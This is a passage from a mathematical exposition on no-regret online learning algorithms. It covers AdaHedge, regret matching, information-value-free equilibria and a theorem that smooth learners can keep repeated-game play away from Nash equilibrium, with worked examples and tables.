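Hartline and colleagues go further in their discussion of open questions, where they call it unlikely that anyone will find non-smooth learners with good guarantees. They offer this view in support of a conjecture that would extend their negative result beyond smooth learners. But the reasons given so far for gradual movement all compare the gap with payoffs of size 1. In the two-action test, every payoff is either 0 or $\varepsilon$, so a learner that measures size only against the payoffs it has already seen has no basis for treating $\varepsilon$ as small.

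AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues developed, is a learner of this kind. It is a version of Hedge that sets its own learning rate from a running measure of how much its uncertainty has cost. In each round it compares its expected loss with a softer average of the losses $\ell_a$, the mix loss:

$$m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln\sum_a p^t_a\, e^{-\eta_t \ell^t_a}, \qquad \delta_t = \sum_a p^t_a\,\ell^t_a - m_t .$$

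The difference $\delta_t$, the mixability gap, is never negative. It is zero when all the actions in play have the same loss, and large when the learner has spread its probability over actions with very different losses. The next learning rate is

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\ln K}{\delta_1+\dots+\delta_t} .$$

AdaHedge starts with an infinite learning rate and splits its play evenly among tied actions. The rate then falls as the mixability gaps accumulate. The algorithm doesn't need the horizon or the range of the losses in advance.

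Consider the two-action test, in which the worse action's loss is $\varepsilon$ and the better action's is 0:

- In round 1, AdaHedge plays each action with probability 0.5. Its expected loss is $\varepsilon/2$ and the mix loss is 0, so $\delta_1 = \varepsilon/2$.
- In round 2, the learning rate is $(\ln 2)/(\varepsilon/2) \approx 1.39/\varepsilon$. The worse action is $\varepsilon$ behind, so its weight relative to the better action is $e^{-1.39} = 1/4$ and its probability is 0.2. The new mixability gap is about $0.083\,\varepsilon$.
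- In round 3, the learning rate is about $1.19/\varepsilon$ and the worse action is $2\varepsilon$ behind, so its probability is about 0.085.

The gap $\varepsilon$ cancels in every round because the learning rate is inversely proportional to it and the lead is directly proportional to it. The next two probabilities are about 0.033 and 0.012. AdaHedge plays the worse action an expected 0.84 times in total, however long the run is and however small the gap is. The two half-sums in the smoothness test therefore can't differ by more than 0.84, whereas smoothness requires a difference that grows in proportion to $T$.

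AdaHedge still has a strong regret guarantee. For losses between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most

$$\sqrt{T\ln K} + \tfrac{16}{3}\ln K + 2 .$$

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 89, compared with 59 for Hedge with the best fixed rate. On the alternating losses that make follow-the-leader fail, the leader keeps losing, which increases the mixability gap and lowers AdaHedge's learning rate to about 0.017 by round 10,000. That is close to the rate someone would have chosen if they knew the number of rounds in advance.

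### Why a scale-invariant learner cannot be smooth

De Rooij and colleagues prove that AdaHedge's probabilities stay the same when all losses are multiplied by a positive number, or when the same amount is added to every action's loss within a round. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, call a learner scale-free if it has the first property. In their comparison of existing algorithms, AdaHedge is scale-free, while Hedge and a standard projected gradient method are not.

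They want this property because many algorithms assume an upper limit on the size of the losses, often implicitly through the learning rate. The guarantee no longer holds if the losses exceed that limit, and the algorithm has more regret than necessary if they are far below it. On the two-action test with a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, Hedge at its best fixed rate loses about 26 points, while AdaHedge loses less than 0.01.

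The cancellation in AdaHedge is an instance of something general. The following argument is an inference from the definitions of scale invariance, no regret and smoothness:

1. Take any scale-invariant learner with no external regret, and run it on the two-action test with a gap of 1. As at any fixed gap, the sum of $w_t$ over the run must be a vanishing share of $T$.
2. Multiplying the payoffs by $\varepsilon$ turns this into the test with gap $\varepsilon$. A scale-invariant learner plays exactly as before, so the sum of $w_t$ is a vanishing share of $T$ at every gap.
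3. The difference between the two half-sums is at most the whole sum. It is therefore also a vanishing share of $T$, whatever gap one chooses for each horizon.

A smooth learner with no regret therefore cannot be scale-invariant. It must depend on some fixed unit of payoff. In Hedge, the learning rate sets that unit.

This argument covers whole families of algorithms. For example, Orabona and Pál's SOLO FTRL can take the form of Hedge with a learning rate of one over the square root of the sum of squared past losses. In the two-action test, the worse action's probability is then $1/(1+e^{\sqrt{t-1}})$, which is 0.5, 0.27 and 0.20 in the first three rounds. This probability falls more slowly than under AdaHedge, but the learner still plays the worse action only about twice in expectation over any run.

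#### The no-swap-regret version

Applying Blum and Mansour's method to AdaHedge gives a learner that has no swap regret but still fails the smoothness test. This matters because the theorem about smooth learners concerns opponents with no swap regret. With two actions, the method runs two copies of AdaHedge, so the total swap regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 178, twice AdaHedge's own bound of 89.

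The combined rule is also scale-invariant. Multiplying all losses by the same number scales both copies' first losses by that number, so their next proposals don't change. As a result, the combined probabilities don't change either, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. The combined rule has no swap regret, and therefore no external regret, so by the argument above it is not smooth.

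This matches a direct calculation for the two-action test, in which the combined rule plays the worse action with probability 0.5, 0.2, 0.070 and 0.017 in the first four rounds, and an expected 0.79 times or so in total. It drops the worse action slightly faster than plain AdaHedge. As the worse action's probability falls, the copy for the better action receives almost the full losses and soon stops recommending the worse one. The other copy receives almost nothing and keeps recommending the worse action about a tenth of the time, but by then it has hardly any influence.

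### Other abrupt learners

De Rooij and colleagues also designed FlipFlop, which alternates between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge, because AdaHedge can be too cautious. A few difficult early rounds lower AdaHedge's learning rate, which spreads its probability more evenly. This adds to the mixability gap, which lowers the rate again. FlipFlop keeps a separate total of the mixability gap for each mode and switches when the current mode's total grows too large compared with the other's. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of follow-the-leader's, plus a constant, and is also of order $\sqrt T$ at worst. In the two-action test, it never plays the worse action after round 1.

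*A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, 2009) introduced NormalHedge, which gives no probability to any action whose total loss is higher than the algorithm's own. After one round of the test, the worse action has lost $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm has lost $\varepsilon/2$, so NormalHedge drops the worse action too.

Regret matching is a much more widely used example. It records how much more each action would have earned than the learner did, and plays each action in proportion to that amount, counting negative amounts as zero. If it begins the test with an even split, the better action has a regret of $\varepsilon/2$ after round 1 and the worse action has $-\varepsilon/2$, so it plays only the better action from round 2 onwards.

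Regret matching nevertheless has no external regret, by a short geometric argument. The positive regrets form a vector. Because the learner plays actions in proportion to this vector, each round's change in the regrets is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the vector grows by no more than the squared length of that change, which is at most 1 with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. After $T$ rounds, the vector's length, and therefore the total regret, is at most $\sqrt T$.

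Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, call the regret matching family indispensable to the best practical solvers for sequential games such as poker. They suggest that it works well partly because it is not smooth. Smoothness here means that a learner's strategy changes only slightly from one round to the next, which differs a little from Hartline and colleagues' definition. An earlier variant that enforced smoothness had better theoretical guarantees but performed worse in practice. Zhang and colleagues built a scale-invariant variant whose average strategies approach equilibrium in zero-sum games at the optimal rate, with an error proportional to $1/T$.

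*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) continues the work on such learners by studying how fast the current strategies of a related rule converge in zero-sum games. These algorithms are hard to reconcile with the view that non-smooth learners with good guarantees are unlikely to exist.

A learner can fail the smoothness test without being scale-invariant. Suppose a learner splits its play evenly in round 1, then follows the leader for as long as the payoffs stay the same. When they first change, it discards its history and starts Hedge with the best fixed rate for the horizon. With payoffs between 0 and 1, round 1 and the round of the change each add at most 1 to its total regret. It has no regret in the rounds between them, and Hedge's bound covers the rest. Its total regret is therefore at most $2 + \sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$, only 2 more than Hedge's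 own bound. But the learner is not smooth, because the payoffs never change in the two-action test and so it never plays the worse action after round 1.

The table compares these learners in the two-action test with 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.01. The regret bounds hold for two actions and any payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Learner | $w_t$ in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Expected plays of the worse action | Bound on total external regret |
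|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, $\eta = 0.0235$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2,558 | 59 |
| AdaHedge | 0.5, 0.2, 0.085 | 0.84 | 89 |
| FlipFlop | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 273 |
| Regret matching | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Follow the leader until payoffs change, then Hedge | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 61 |

All five bounds are of order $\sqrt T$, but only Hedge is smooth, so a regret guarantee does not imply smoothness, though smoothness is common among standard algorithms.

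### The effect of earlier payoffs

The difference between these learners and Hedge depends on starting the test with no earlier losses. Suppose AdaHedge first runs for 10,000 rounds on the alternating losses and then faces a constant gap of 0.01. Its learning rate is about 0.017 when the gap appears, so it takes roughly 13,000 more rounds to reduce the worse action's probability to 0.1. Without the earlier losses, it would pass 0.1 by the third round. The learner that waits for payoffs to change would also be running Hedge by the time the gap appeared. When other payoffs vary much more than the gap, these learners also adjust gradually, for the same reasons as Hedge.

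In the games in Hartline and colleagues' proof, the smooth learner faces the two-action test, so there is no such variation. AdaHedge would settle on the better action within a few rounds, so the proof does not apply to it. This does not show whether some other game would keep AdaHedge away from equilibrium.

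## When must a learner earn more than the best fixed action?

According to the theorem about smooth learners, the record of play stays away from every Nash equilibrium because it stays away from a larger set that contains them all, the information-value-free equilibria (IVFE). In an IVFE, neither player earns more than they would by always playing their best fixed action. On some sequences of payoffs, a learner with no swap regret must beat every fixed action by a constant amount per round, so play can end up outside the IVFE.

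### The information-value-free equilibrium

Hartline and colleagues define an IVFE as a correlated equilibrium $\tau$ that meets one more condition for each player. For the learner, the condition is

$$\sum_{a,b}\tau(a,b)\,u(a,b)\;\le\;\max_{a^*}\sum_{a,b}\tau(a,b)\,u(a^*,b).$$

This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium with the inequality reversed. Every correlated equilibrium also satisfies the original inequality, so in an IVFE, following the mediator gives the same payoff as the best fixed action.

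Every Nash equilibrium is an IVFE. When the players randomise independently, a player's expected payoff is an average of what the actions in their mix would earn, so at least one of those actions earns at least that much. The converse is false, as a small game shows. The row player chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the column player chooses $b_1$ or $b_2$.

| Actions played | Row player earns | Column player earns |
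|---|---|---|
| $(a_1,b_1)$ | 5 | 1 |
| $(a_1,b_2)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(a_2,b_1)$ | 4 | 4 |
| $(a_2,b_2)$ | 1 | 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_2,b_2)$, and one in which both players mix evenly. Suppose a mediator draws $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_2,b_1)$ or $(a_2,b_2)$ with probability 1/3 each and tells each player only their own action. If the row player hears $a_1$, the column player must have heard $b_1$, so $a_1$ yields 5 and $a_2$ yields 4. If the row player hears $a_2$, then $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equally likely, and both actions yield 2.5 on average. Following the recommendation is therefore always a best response for the row player. By symmetry, the same is true for the column player, so this distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

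Each player earns 10/3. The row player would earn the same by always playing $a_1$, because $b_1$ comes up two-thirds of the time and $5 \times 2/3 = 10/3$. The distribution is therefore an IVFE. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because $a_1$ and $b_2$ each have probability 1/3 but never occur together.

A fair coin toss between $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ is a correlated equilibrium but not an IVFE. Each player earns 3 on average but would earn 2.5 from any fixed action.

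| Distribution | Each player earns | Best fixed action earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players mix evenly (Nash) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Three pairs, 1/3 each (IVFE) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the pure equilibria | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A recommendation can be informative without helping the player earn more. In the three-way draw, a row player who hears $a_1$ learns the opponent's action for certain, but $a_1$ is a best response after either recommendation, so the player loses nothing by always playing $a_1$. In general, a correlated equilibrium meets the extra condition for a player exactly when a single action is a best response after every recommendation that player might hear. The coin toss has no such action, because $a_1$ is better after one outcome and $a_2$ after the other.

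### One linear program per pair of actions

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities $\tau(a,b)$, so a linear program can find one. The extra condition is not linear, because it contains a maximum over actions. The coin toss shows the difficulty, because both pure equilibria are IVFEs but their average is not.

Hartline and colleagues avoid the maximum by guessing which actions attain it. For an action $s$ of the row player and an action $t$ of the column player, they add two linear constraints to those for a correlated equilibrium. The row player must not earn more than they would by always playing $s$, and the column player must not earn more than they would by always playing $t$. Any solution is an IVFE, and every IVFE is a solution for at least one pair $(s,t)$.

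The algorithm tries every pair. If both players have 10 actions, it solves at most 100 linear programs, each with 100 unknown probabilities. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole search takes polynomial time. The game above has four programs. The three-way draw is a solution to the one for $(a_1,b_2)$, while the coin toss violates the added constraints in all four.

At least one program always has a solution, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is an IVFE. The algorithm doesn't need to find that equilibrium, which would be much harder. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so each $\tau(a,b)$ must be a product of two unknown probabilities, and a linear program cannot include that constraint. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player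 game.

### A lower limit on external regret

For the record of play, the right-hand side of the extra condition minus the left-hand side is the learner's external regret, so the condition requires that this regret not be negative. If both players have no swap regret and neither player's external regret stays below zero as the horizon grows, the record converges to the set of IVFEs. Hartline and colleagues measure a record's distance from this set by its largest violation of any condition for either player. For the coin toss, that distance is 0.5.

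A learner can meet either requirement alone. Blum and Mansour's method gives no swap regret against any opponent. A learner can easily avoid negative external regret by repeating one action forever, since it then cannot earn more than the best fixed action. Hedge with a fixed learning rate also avoids negative external regret, while keeping its external regret small.

De Rooij and colleagues prove the facts behind this in a short lemma. Let $L_a$ be the total loss of action $a$ so far, let $K$ be the number of actions, and define the potential

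$$V = -\frac1\eta \ln \sum_a e^{-\eta L_a}.$$

Hedge plays each action in proportion to its term in this sum. When the losses $\ell_a$ of a round arrive, the sum changes by a factor of $\sum_a p_a e^{-\eta \ell_a}$, so $V$ changes by

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_a p_a e^{-\eta\ell_a}\;\le\;\sum_a p_a\ell_a .$$

The left side is the mix loss that AdaHedge uses to set its learning rate, and the right side is Hedge's expected loss. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because the exponential function is convex. Summing over the rounds shows that Hedge's total loss is at least the total change in $V$.

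At the start, every $L_a$ is zero and $V = -(\ln K)/\eta$. At the end, the sum has $K$ terms, and the largest belongs to the action with the smallest total loss, so $V$ is at least $\min_a L_a - (\ln K)/\eta$. $V$ has therefore increased by at least $\min_a L_a$, and Hedge has lost at least as much as the best fixed action. This holds for every sequence of losses and every fixed learning rate.

#### Decreasing learning rates

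The best fixed rate depends on the horizon. A common alternative that does not need the horizon in advance is to lower the rate as play continues. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, studied how far such a learner can outperform the best fixed action. If Hedge uses the rate $2\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$ in round $t$ and losses lie between 0 and 1, then

$$-\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln K}\;\le\;\text{Total external regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{T\ln K}.$$

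With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the total lies between −52 and 105. Regret per round therefore goes to zero from both sides.

The lower limit follows from the same potential. Lowering $\eta$ between rounds can only lower $V$, so Hedge's total loss is still at least the overall change in $V$. But the term $(\ln K)/\eta$ is now larger at the end than at the start and no longer cancels. The remainder is

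$$-\ln K\left(\frac{1}{\eta_T}-\frac{1}{\eta_1}\right) = -\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\,\bigl(\sqrt T-1\bigr).$$

The argument also applies to AdaHedge, whose learning rate never increases. Its total external regret is at least minus the sum of its mixability gaps, and that sum is at most of order $\sqrt T$. A learner can therefore keep its external regret near zero without being smooth.

Decreasing learning rates can produce negative regret. With two actions and losses of 0 or 1, Guzmán and colleagues find the sequence most favorable to a version of decreasing Hedge. One action is better for almost the whole first half, the two tie for two rounds, and then the other is better. The learning rate is lower while the first action's lead shrinks than it was while the lead grew. The learner therefore puts less weight on the first action for the same lead, and loses less when that action starts to do badly.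 Its gain over the best fixed action is of order $\sqrt T$, so no bound on this gain can be of a smaller order.

Some no-regret methods gain much more than this in other settings. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster predicts a number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is half the squared error. The outcomes are zeros for the first half and ones for the second, so the best fixed forecast is 0.5. A standard method that updates on the gradients of past losses beats this forecast by at least $3T/64$, up to terms of order $\sqrt T$. The gradients are small while its forecasts are accurate, so the early rounds do little to hold its forecasts near zero, and they move quickly towards one when the outcomes change.

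#### Why anyone would want such a limit

One use is fairness between groups. In a scheme that Avrim Blum and colleagues proposed in 2018, each round belongs to one of several groups of people, and the actions are predictors that each have the same average error on every group. A separate copy of Hedge chooses among the predictors for each group. The upper limit on regret keeps each group's error from rising much above the best predictor's, and the lower limit keeps it from falling much below, which would also create a difference between groups.

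Guzmán and colleagues extend the scheme to decreasing rates. The average errors of any two groups then differ by at most $1.5\sqrt{(\ln K)/T_0}$, where $K$ is the number of predictors and $T_0$ is the number of rounds for the smallest group. With $K = 10$ and $T_0 = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 0.023. Hartline and colleagues point out that the scheme would not work if it also required no swap regret.

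### The conflict with swap regret

Hartline and colleagues' example has the same payoffs as the four-round table used to introduce swap regret. The opponent has two actions, which the paper calls states.

| Learner plays | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent plays state 1 for 500 rounds and then state 2 for 500. Over the whole run, action 1 would earn $250-500=-250$ and actions 2 and 3 would each earn 0, so the best fixed action would earn 0.

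Consider a learner that has no swap regret against any opponent. For simplicity, suppose its swap regret is never positive and the learner plays one action per round with certainty.

The learner must play action 1 in each of the first 500 rounds because the opponent might never switch. If state 1 lasted for all 1,000 rounds, playing action 2 or 3 in any round would add to the learner's swap regret, because replacing that action with action 1 would have earned more. The learner therefore has 250 points after round 500.

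After the switch, the learner may keep playing action 1 for a while, losing 1 point each round. Once it has played action 1 more than 250 times in state 2, its total from that action is negative, and the rule "replace 1 with 3" would have increased its score. So it can play action 1 at most 250 times in the second half.

The learner cannot play action 3 in the second half. It never played action 3 in state 1, so every use of it would fall in state 2, where action 2 earns 1 point more. The learner must therefore play action 2 in the remaining rounds, which number at least 250. Those rounds earn at least as much as action 1 loses after the switch, so the learner keeps its 250 points. Its external regret is at most −250, or at most −1/4 per round.

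A real learner has some swap regret, if only because it doesn't know in round 1 which action is best. Suppose its total swap regret is at most $R$ on any sequence of this length. The same steps then show that it earns at least $250-R$ in the first half and at least $-2R$ in the second. Over $T$ rounds, the total is at least $T/4-3R$. The $3R$ term matters in short runs. For Blum and Mansour's method with multiplicative weights, Hartline bounds swap regret per round by $2nh\sqrt{(\ln n)/T}$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $h$ is the payoff range. Here $n=3$ and $h=2$. At 1,000 rounds the bound is too large to guarantee any gain, but at a million rounds it is 0.0126, and the learner must earn at least 0.21 per round.

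On the same payoffs, by contrast, fixed-rate Hedge almost always plays the action with the highest total so far when the run is long compared with $1/\eta$. Action 1 has 250 points at round 500 and loses 1 per round from then on, so it leads until about round 750. Action 2 has a total of −250 at that point because of its losses in the first half, and it does not catch up with action 3 until round 1,000. Hedge therefore switches from action 1 to action 3 and plays it for the last 250 rounds, although action 2 earns 1 point in each of them. Hedge ends with a total of about 0 and a swap regret of about 250. With $\eta=0.1$ and 1,000 rounds, its total is about −5 and its swap regret is about 239.

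| Play over the 1,000 rounds | Earns | External regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 3 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge in the limit: action 1 for 750 rounds, then action 3 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Action 1 for 750 rounds, then action 2 | 250 | −250 | 0 |
| Action 1 for 500 rounds, then action 2 | 750 | −750 | 0 |

The first row shows why the argument needs a learner that has no swap regret whatever the opponent does. Someone who knew the sequence in advance could play action 3 in every round and have neither swap regret nor negative external regret. But if state 1 lasted for all 1,000 rounds, the same play would have a swap regret of 500.

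Hartline and colleagues conclude from this example that, in this game, no learner with no swap regret against every opponent can guarantee by itself that its external regret will be nonnegative. This corollary holds for any horizon and whether or not the learner is smooth, so it also covers the no-swap-regret version of AdaHedge. It is a problem for some earlier work on designing contracts and other mechanisms for learning agents. For example, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) modelled an agent with no private information as one with nonnegative external regret, using a version of regret that takes the mechanism into account, and assumed that agents could satisfy this condition.

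### What "valuable information" means

The equilibrium takes its name from information economics, where a decision maker faces an unknown state, observes a signal that may be correlated with it, and then acts. The signal is valuable if acting on it earns more than the best action chosen without it. Hartline and colleagues apply this framework to the record of play, treating the opponent's action as the state and the learner's own action in the same round as the signal.

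A player's own action can be treated as a signal to that player. Hartline explains this in terms of timing. If a learner plays different actions in different rounds, its choices reveal that something relevant to its payoffs changed between those rounds. The learner has no swap regret only if it made the best possible use of that information.

Take the learner that plays action 1 for 750 rounds and then action 2. In a randomly drawn round, the two states are equally likely, and no action earns more than 0 on average without further information. If the learner played action 2 in that round, the state must be state 2, and action 2 earns 1. If the learner played action 1, state 1 has probability 2/3, and the best average payoff is still 0. The learner plays action 2 in a quarter of the rounds, so knowing the learner's action is worth 1/4 per round.

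For any record of play, the formulas for the two kinds of regret give the signal's value directly:

$$\text{Swap regret} - \text{External regret} = \sum_a \max_{a'}\sum_b \tau_T(a,b)\,u(a',b)\;-\;\max_{a'}\sum_{a,b}\tau_T(a,b)\,u(a',b).$$

The first term on the right is the most the learner could earn by responding to the signal, and the second is the most it could earn by ignoring the signal. In the table, the difference between the two terms is 0 for the learner that always plays action 3, 250 for both learners that change at round 750, and 750 for the one that changes immediately.

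In this example, Hedge's play contains as much valuable information as the play of the learner with no swap regret, because its switch to action 3 coincides with state 2 as reliably as the other learner's switch to action 2. But Hedge doesn't use this information, so the 250 points count as swap regret instead of earnings. A learner with no swap regret has to use any information its play reveals, and its external regret therefore falls below zero by the full value of that information.

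"Information" in this sense does not require a message, a shared data source or an intention to communicate. The paper's argument about rules for pricing algorithms uses the same sense. The two drivers who take turns at a junction also produce valuable information, worth 1/2 per round to each of them, because a driver's own move reveals whose turn it is.

In a two-player zero-sum game, valuable information cannot persist between players with no swap regret. The earlier proof showed that the learner's average payoff is at most $u(\bar p,\bar q)+R_2$, where $R_2$ is the opponent's external regret. Some fixed action earns at least $u(\bar p,\bar q)$ against $\bar q$, so the learner can beat the best fixed action by at most $R_2$, which vanishes if the opponent has no external regret.

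The opponent in the two-state example changes state halfway through regardless of its own payoffs, so it need not have low regret. The main theorem replaces this schedule with a smooth learner, whose gradual move from one action to another has a similar effect.

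## How can a smooth learner keep play away from Nash equilibrium?

In the two-state example, the opponent changed state on a fixed schedule and ignored its own payoffs. For the main theorem, Hartline and colleagues need an opponent that learns, so they build a game in which a smooth learner moves so slowly from one action to another that the other player faces a changing environment for the whole run.

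### The theorem and its corollary

The smooth learner is the row player and its opponent is the column player. For any smooth learner, there is a constant $\kappa > 0$ and a sequence of games $G_1, G_2, \dots$, one for each horizon. The constant depends only on how the learner behaves in the two-action test. Suppose that the column player's algorithm has no swap regret against every smooth learner. If the two players play $G_T$ for $T$ rounds, the record of play $\tau_T$ satisfies

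$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\; d(\tau_T) \;\ge\; \kappa ,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the set of IVFEs, the largest violation of any condition for either player. In other words, for any number below $\kappa$, the distance exceeds that number at every sufficiently long horizon.

In a $\kappa$-Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and neither can gain more than $\kappa$ by deviating. Every such equilibrium meets all the IVFE conditions to within $\kappa$. Hartline and colleagues conclude as a corollary that, for a suitable constant, the record is not a $\kappa$-Nash equilibrium of $G_T$ at any sufficiently large $T$.

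The game in this theorem can depend on both the learner and the horizon. The theorem does not identify a single game that keeps smooth learners away from equilibrium at every horizon, and it does not show how common such games are.

Hartline and colleagues fix the column player's algorithm before they choose the games, but their construction never uses it, so the same games work against every column player with the required guarantee. Only the row player has to be smooth, so the column player could be, for example, the no-swap-regret version of AdaHedge. The Blum–Mansour version of multiplicative weights can fill both roles, since it is smooth and has no swap regret.

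### The game

The row player chooses U or D, and the column player chooses L, M or R. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | $0,\; 1-\bar w-\beta$ | $0,\; \bar w-1$ | $0,\; 0$ |
| D | $\varepsilon,\; -\bar w-\beta$ | $\varepsilon,\; \bar w$ | $\varepsilon,\; 0$ |

The row player earns 0 from U and $\varepsilon$ from D, whatever the column player does. It is therefore in the two-action test, and $w_t$ is its probability of playing U in round $t$. Because the column player cannot influence these probabilities, Hartline and colleagues can calculate all of them before they choose the column player's payoffs. They set $\varepsilon$ to a gap at which the learner passes the smoothness test, and define

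$$\bar w = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t, \qquad A = \sum_{t:\,w_t>\bar w}(w_t-\bar w), \qquad \beta = \frac{A}{4T}.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average probability of U, and $A$ is the total excess of $w_t$ over $\bar w$ in the rounds when $w_t$ is higher. The margin $\beta$ is a quarter of this excess per round.

With these payoffs, the column player's actions are worth the following amounts in round $t$:

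$$\text{L}:\; w_t-\bar w-\beta, \qquad \text{M}:\; \bar w-w_t, \qquad \text{R}:\; 0 .$$

Early in the run, the row player still plays U more often than its average over the whole run, so L has a positive payoff. Later it plays U less often than that average, so M has a positive payoff. Playing L throughout would earn $-\beta T$, and playing M or R throughout would earn 0. The best fixed action therefore earns 0, so a column player with positive total earnings has done better than every fixed action.

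If the margin $\beta$ were 0, the column player could play L throughout and earn 0 in total, and no replacement for L would have earned more. The record would then come arbitrarily close to meeting the IVFE conditions. A positive $\beta$ rules this out because playing L throughout loses $\beta T$, but $\beta$ is small enough that L still earns a good payoff at the start.

Smoothness keeps $\beta$ from vanishing as the horizon grows. In the smoothness test, the sum of $w_t$ over the first half of the run exceeds the sum over the second half by at least $cT$, so $w_t-\bar w$ sums to at least $cT/2$ over the first half. Dropping any negative terms cannot lower this sum, so $A \ge cT/2$ and $\beta \ge c/8$.

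Since D always pays the row player more than U, the game has only one exact Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose D and M. The row player loses only $\varepsilon$ by playing U, however, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the horizon, so the learner is still moving away from U when the run ends. (With a fixed gap, it would have time to finish.)

#### An earlier game that exploits a slow learner

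*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) also describes a 2×3 game in which an opponent exploits a learner's delay. The opponent plays one action for the first half of the run and another for the second. A mean-based learner keeps choosing by the payoff totals built up in the first half, so it responds badly after the change. The opponent earns about 1 per round, compared with at most 0 if it committed to a fixed mix of actions and the learner responded optimally.

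That opponent plans its schedule to exploit the learner. In $G_T$, the slow learner creates the changing environment, and the column player benefits without any plan beyond keeping its regret low.

The same paper shows that a learner with only two actions and no external regret also has no swap regret. Apart from leaving everything unchanged, such a learner has only three replacement rules: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules. The row player in $G_T$ has two actions, so ordinary multiplicative weights gives it no swap regret. When the column player also has none, the record comes arbitrarily close to meeting every condition for a correlated equilibrium. It stays away from the IVFEs only because the column player earns too much.

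### Why the column player must earn early

Assume for simplicity that $w_t$ never rises. The definition of smoothness allows a vanishing share of exceptions, which add only a vanishing error per round. Let $s$ be the last round in which $w_t > \bar w + \beta$. Up to round $s$, L has a positive payoff in every round, and its total is

$$\sum_{t\le s}(w_t-\bar w-\beta)\;\ge\; A-\beta T \;=\; 3\beta T .$$

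M has a negative payoff in all these rounds.

A different row player could behave exactly like the real one up to round $s$, then play U with probability $\bar w + \beta$ in every later round. In those later rounds, L and R give the column player 0 and M gives $-\beta$, so the column player can't add to its total payoff. Always playing L would have earned at least $3\beta T$ by round $s$. A column player with no regret against this different row player must therefore earn at least $3\beta T$ in the first $s$ rounds, apart from an error that is a vanishing share of $T$.

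The column player's algorithm receives the same payoffs from both row players before round $s$, so it must play the same way against the real one and earn the same amount up to round $s$.

These earnings must come from L, since M yields a loss in those rounds and R yields nothing. Each round of L yields less than 1, so the column player must play L in at least $3\beta T$ rounds in expectation. The share of all play that falls on L, $f_L$, is therefore at least $3\beta$ in the limit.

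This step is why the theorem assumes that the column player has no swap regret against every smooth learner, including the imagined frozen row player. Hartline and colleagues prove that this row player is smooth too. That proof is unnecessary if the column player's guarantee holds against any sequence of payoffs, as it does for Blum and Mansour's method.

### Why early earnings lead to an excess over every fixed action

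The column player eventually has to stop playing L, because L loses more in the later rounds than it gains in the early ones. M gives a positive payoff in the later rounds, and a player with no swap regret necessarily gets some of it.

We write all amounts as averages over the $T$ rounds and ignore errors that vanish. Let $\ell$ and $m$ be what the column player earns while playing L and M, and let $x$ be what it would have earned by playing M whenever it played R. The column player's total earnings are $E = \ell + m$.

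1. In every round, the payoffs of L and M add up to $-\beta$. If the column player had played M whenever it played L, that part of its play would have earned $-\ell-\beta f_L$.
2. M's payoffs over the whole run add up to 0. Splitting this sum according to the action the column player actually chose gives $(-\ell-\beta f_L)+m+x=0$, and therefore $m=\ell+\beta f_L-x$.
3. Adding $\ell$ to both sides gives
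$$E = 2\ell+\beta f_L-x .$$
4. Replacing L with R must not be profitable, so $\ell \ge 0$. Replacing R with M must not be profitable either, so $x \le 0$.

Together these give

$$E \;\ge\; \beta f_L .$$

Hartline and colleagues finish the proof by contradiction. Suppose the record stays less than $\beta^2$ from the set of IVFEs. Then $E$ is less than $\beta^2$, since the best fixed action earns 0, and so $f_L$ is less than $\beta$. The column player therefore plays L in fewer than $\beta T$ rounds and cannot earn more than $\beta T$ from L. But the column player must earn at least $3\beta T$ from L in the first $s$ rounds alone.

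The distance is therefore at least $\beta^2 \ge c^2/64$. The same inequalities give a slightly better bound without a proof by contradiction. Since $E \ge \beta f_L$ and $f_L \ge 3\beta$, the column player's excess is at least $3\beta^2$.

### Multiplicative weights in numbers

If the row player uses multiplicative weights with $\varepsilon = 2/(\eta T)$, then $w_t$ is close to $1/(1+e^{2t/T})$ on a long run. Integrating this curve gives

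$$\bar w = 1-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+e^2}{2} \approx 0.283, \qquad \frac AT \approx 0.0486, \qquad \beta \approx 0.0122 .$$

These values do not depend on the horizon, so in the limit only $\varepsilon$ changes from one game to the next. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. The column player's expected payoffs change over the run as follows.

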